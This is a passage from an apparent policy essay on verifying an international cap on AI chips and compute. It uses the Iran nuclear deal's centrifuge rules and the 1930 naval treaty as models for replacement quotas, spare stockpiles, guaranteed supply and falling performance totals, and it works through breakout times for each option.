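The parties could measure chips' actual performance instead of relying on datasheets. The Iran deal expressed a centrifuge's output in separative work units (SWU), a measure of how much enrichment the machine does. EEAS's *Procedure to determine the SWU attribution to the IR-1, IR-2m and IR-4* (2016) called for measuring newer centrifuges while they ran in linked groups called cascades. The results would have determined Iran's total capacity in the deal's 11th to 13th years, when the country could install more advanced machines.

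A comparable test for AI chips would run the same training job on a few hundred connected chips and record how long it took. The result would reflect memory and data links as well as computing speed. An owner could still use poor software to make the chips seem slow, so inspectors would want to choose the software or compare results from several parties. The Iranian procedure is weak evidence that such a system lasts, because the United States left the deal in 2018, before the parties needed to use the procedure.

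### Ending production

If neither party can install new chips, performance no longer affects replacements. Both stocks shrink as chips fail, and after five years both breakout times are 15.5 months.

Naval powers agreed to a similar halt in 1930. In Article 1 of the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, published by NavWeaps, they gave up their right to start building replacement battleships from 1931 through 1936, except to replace ships lost by accident.

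The breakout times in the example are equal on the assumption that both parties' chips fail at the same rate. If one party lost 2% of its chips a year and the other lost 9%, their breakout times after five years would be 13.3 and 19.2 months, respectively. The second party would then want an exception for unusual losses, like the one for ships.

The parties could make that exception without restarting production if they first reduced the number of chips in use. Each party in the example could seal 20,000 of its 100,000 chips in monitored storage, which would immediately raise its breakout time from 12 months to 15. At a 5% failure rate, the 80,000 chips in use would need 4,000 replacements a year, so the 20,000 spares would last five years. Iran similarly replaced failed centrifuges with stored ones after the nuclear deal moved most of them into storage.

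Unlike letting the stock shrink, setting aside spares keeps the parties' legal computing power constant, and a party with more chip failures than expected can use more of its spares. It also doesn't leave the non-producer dependent on its rival. If a party seized its spares on the first day, it would have 100,000 chips and a breakout time of 12 months, no shorter than at the start. After five years, the parties would have to set aside more chips, accept a shrinking stock or allow production.

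All these versions require inspectors to watch the factories and look for stored parts. The Iran deal is again a model. It required Iran to declare its existing rotor tubes and bellows, two essential centrifuge parts, and the machines that made them. The IAEA could number the parts and monitor the machines for 20 years. For AI chips, the equivalent parts would be logic dies and HBM.

### Supplying the weaker party

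A guaranteed supply makes the two breakout times equal under any replacement rule, but the rule determines how much the non-producer loses if deliveries stop. When both parties install the latest chips, the producer has about 1.5 times the non-producer's computing power one year after a cutoff. Under a vintage limit or a performance total, it has only 1.05 times as much, because the non-producer loses the 5% of its chips that fail. Dependence is therefore much less dangerous when deliveries only replace failed chips than when they also keep upgrading the stock.

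The Iran deal included a promise of this kind for a research reactor that needed uranium enriched beyond the level the deal allowed Iran to produce. If Iran couldn't buy the material commercially, the other parties had to supply it for the reactor's lifetime. They would deliver at most about five kilograms at a time, and only after the IAEA had verified that Iran had made the previous delivery into reactor fuel or into targets, the pieces of uranium irradiated to produce isotopes. Iran had to give notice two years before its fuel reserve ran out, and the new material had to be available at least six months before that date.

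Small deliveries would also work well for replacement chips. A non-producer that loses 5,000 chips a year could receive 1,250 every three months, after inspectors had confirmed that the same number of failed chips had been destroyed. If it seized a delivery without giving up the old chips, it would gain at most 1.25% more computing power.

The non-producer could also receive a partial supply of new chips. BIS's January rule limits exports of each chip model to China to 50% of the total TPP that the company has shipped to US customers. Suppose the cap limited only the number of chips, and the non-producer could buy 10,000 current models a year while the producer installed 20,000. After five years, the non-producer's breakout time would be 5.7 months and the producer's 3.8, a ratio of 1.5 instead of 4.1. Supplying the non-producer with half as many chips as the producer installs would therefore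 remove most of the imbalance, but both parties could then break out much sooner than at the start.

### Combining the rules

A cap on total performance keeps the producer from gaining computing power, but it lets the producer replace 100,000 chips with 17,700 newer ones. The parties could prevent this by adding a replacement quota that allows new chips only to make up for performance lost through failures. After five years at a 5% annual failure rate, the producer would have installed about 9,300 new chips and would still own 77,400 of the originals. The stock would have the same total performance as at the start and would be almost as large and as hard to hide.

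The quota would also keep production low, which helps monitors at the factories. But inspectors would again have to confirm that every chip reported as failed was really broken. Under a performance total alone, they wouldn't need to know why an owner replaced a chip, as long as the owner destroyed enough old ones. At a 5% failure rate, each party would report about 14 failures a day, so inspectors would probably collect broken chips and test them in batches.

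Neither rule deals with better algorithms. To keep breakout times at 12 months, the parties would have to recalculate the total regularly and lower it as training became more efficient. If efficiency rose 1.3-fold a year, the total would have to fall to the equivalent of 26,900 original chips after five years.

Lowering the total would also make the two breakout times equal. By the fifth year, the non-producer would still have 77,400 working chips, far more than it could legally keep. Both parties would be destroying chips to stay within the limit, so the non-producer wouldn't need replacements. The total only has to fall as fast as the non-producer's chips fail. If algorithms didn't improve, a reduction of 5% a year would give both parties a breakout time of 15.5 months, even if nobody promised the non-producer replacements and the factories stayed open.

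Lowering the total to offset better algorithms would require deep cuts, though, and their size depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. If they improve 1.3-fold a year, each party would give up almost three-quarters of its computing power in five years. If they improve threefold a year, the total would have to fall to the equivalent of about 410 original chips. Few governments would accept that, and a hidden cluster of a few hundred chips would then matter as much as the entire legal stock. A performance total can compensate for slow algorithmic progress, but at the faster estimates the parties would have to restrict research as well.

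If lowering the total at each recalculation required both parties' consent, the party that benefited from delay could block it. The agreement could instead have the total fall automatically every year unless both parties vote to stop it. That would also reduce the commitment problem, since the non-producer wouldn't have to win a new concession from a stronger rival each time.

The Iran deal instead used a schedule to relax its limits. After eight years, Iran could begin making up to 200 IR-6 and 200 IR-8 advanced centrifuges a year. For the first two years of production, it had to make them without rotors, the spinning parts that separate uranium, so it couldn't use them. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Iran deal analysis* warned that the stored machines would give Iran a "surge capacity" as soon as the initial limits ended.

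The full plan for this growth was secret until the Associated Press obtained it. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group that tracks nuclear programs, argued in *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016) that the plan should have been public. Outsiders could then have calculated how Iran's breakout time would change in the later years. The parties to a compute cap could publish its schedule, unit of performance and replacement rule from the start, so that each could work out its rival's future breakout time before signing.
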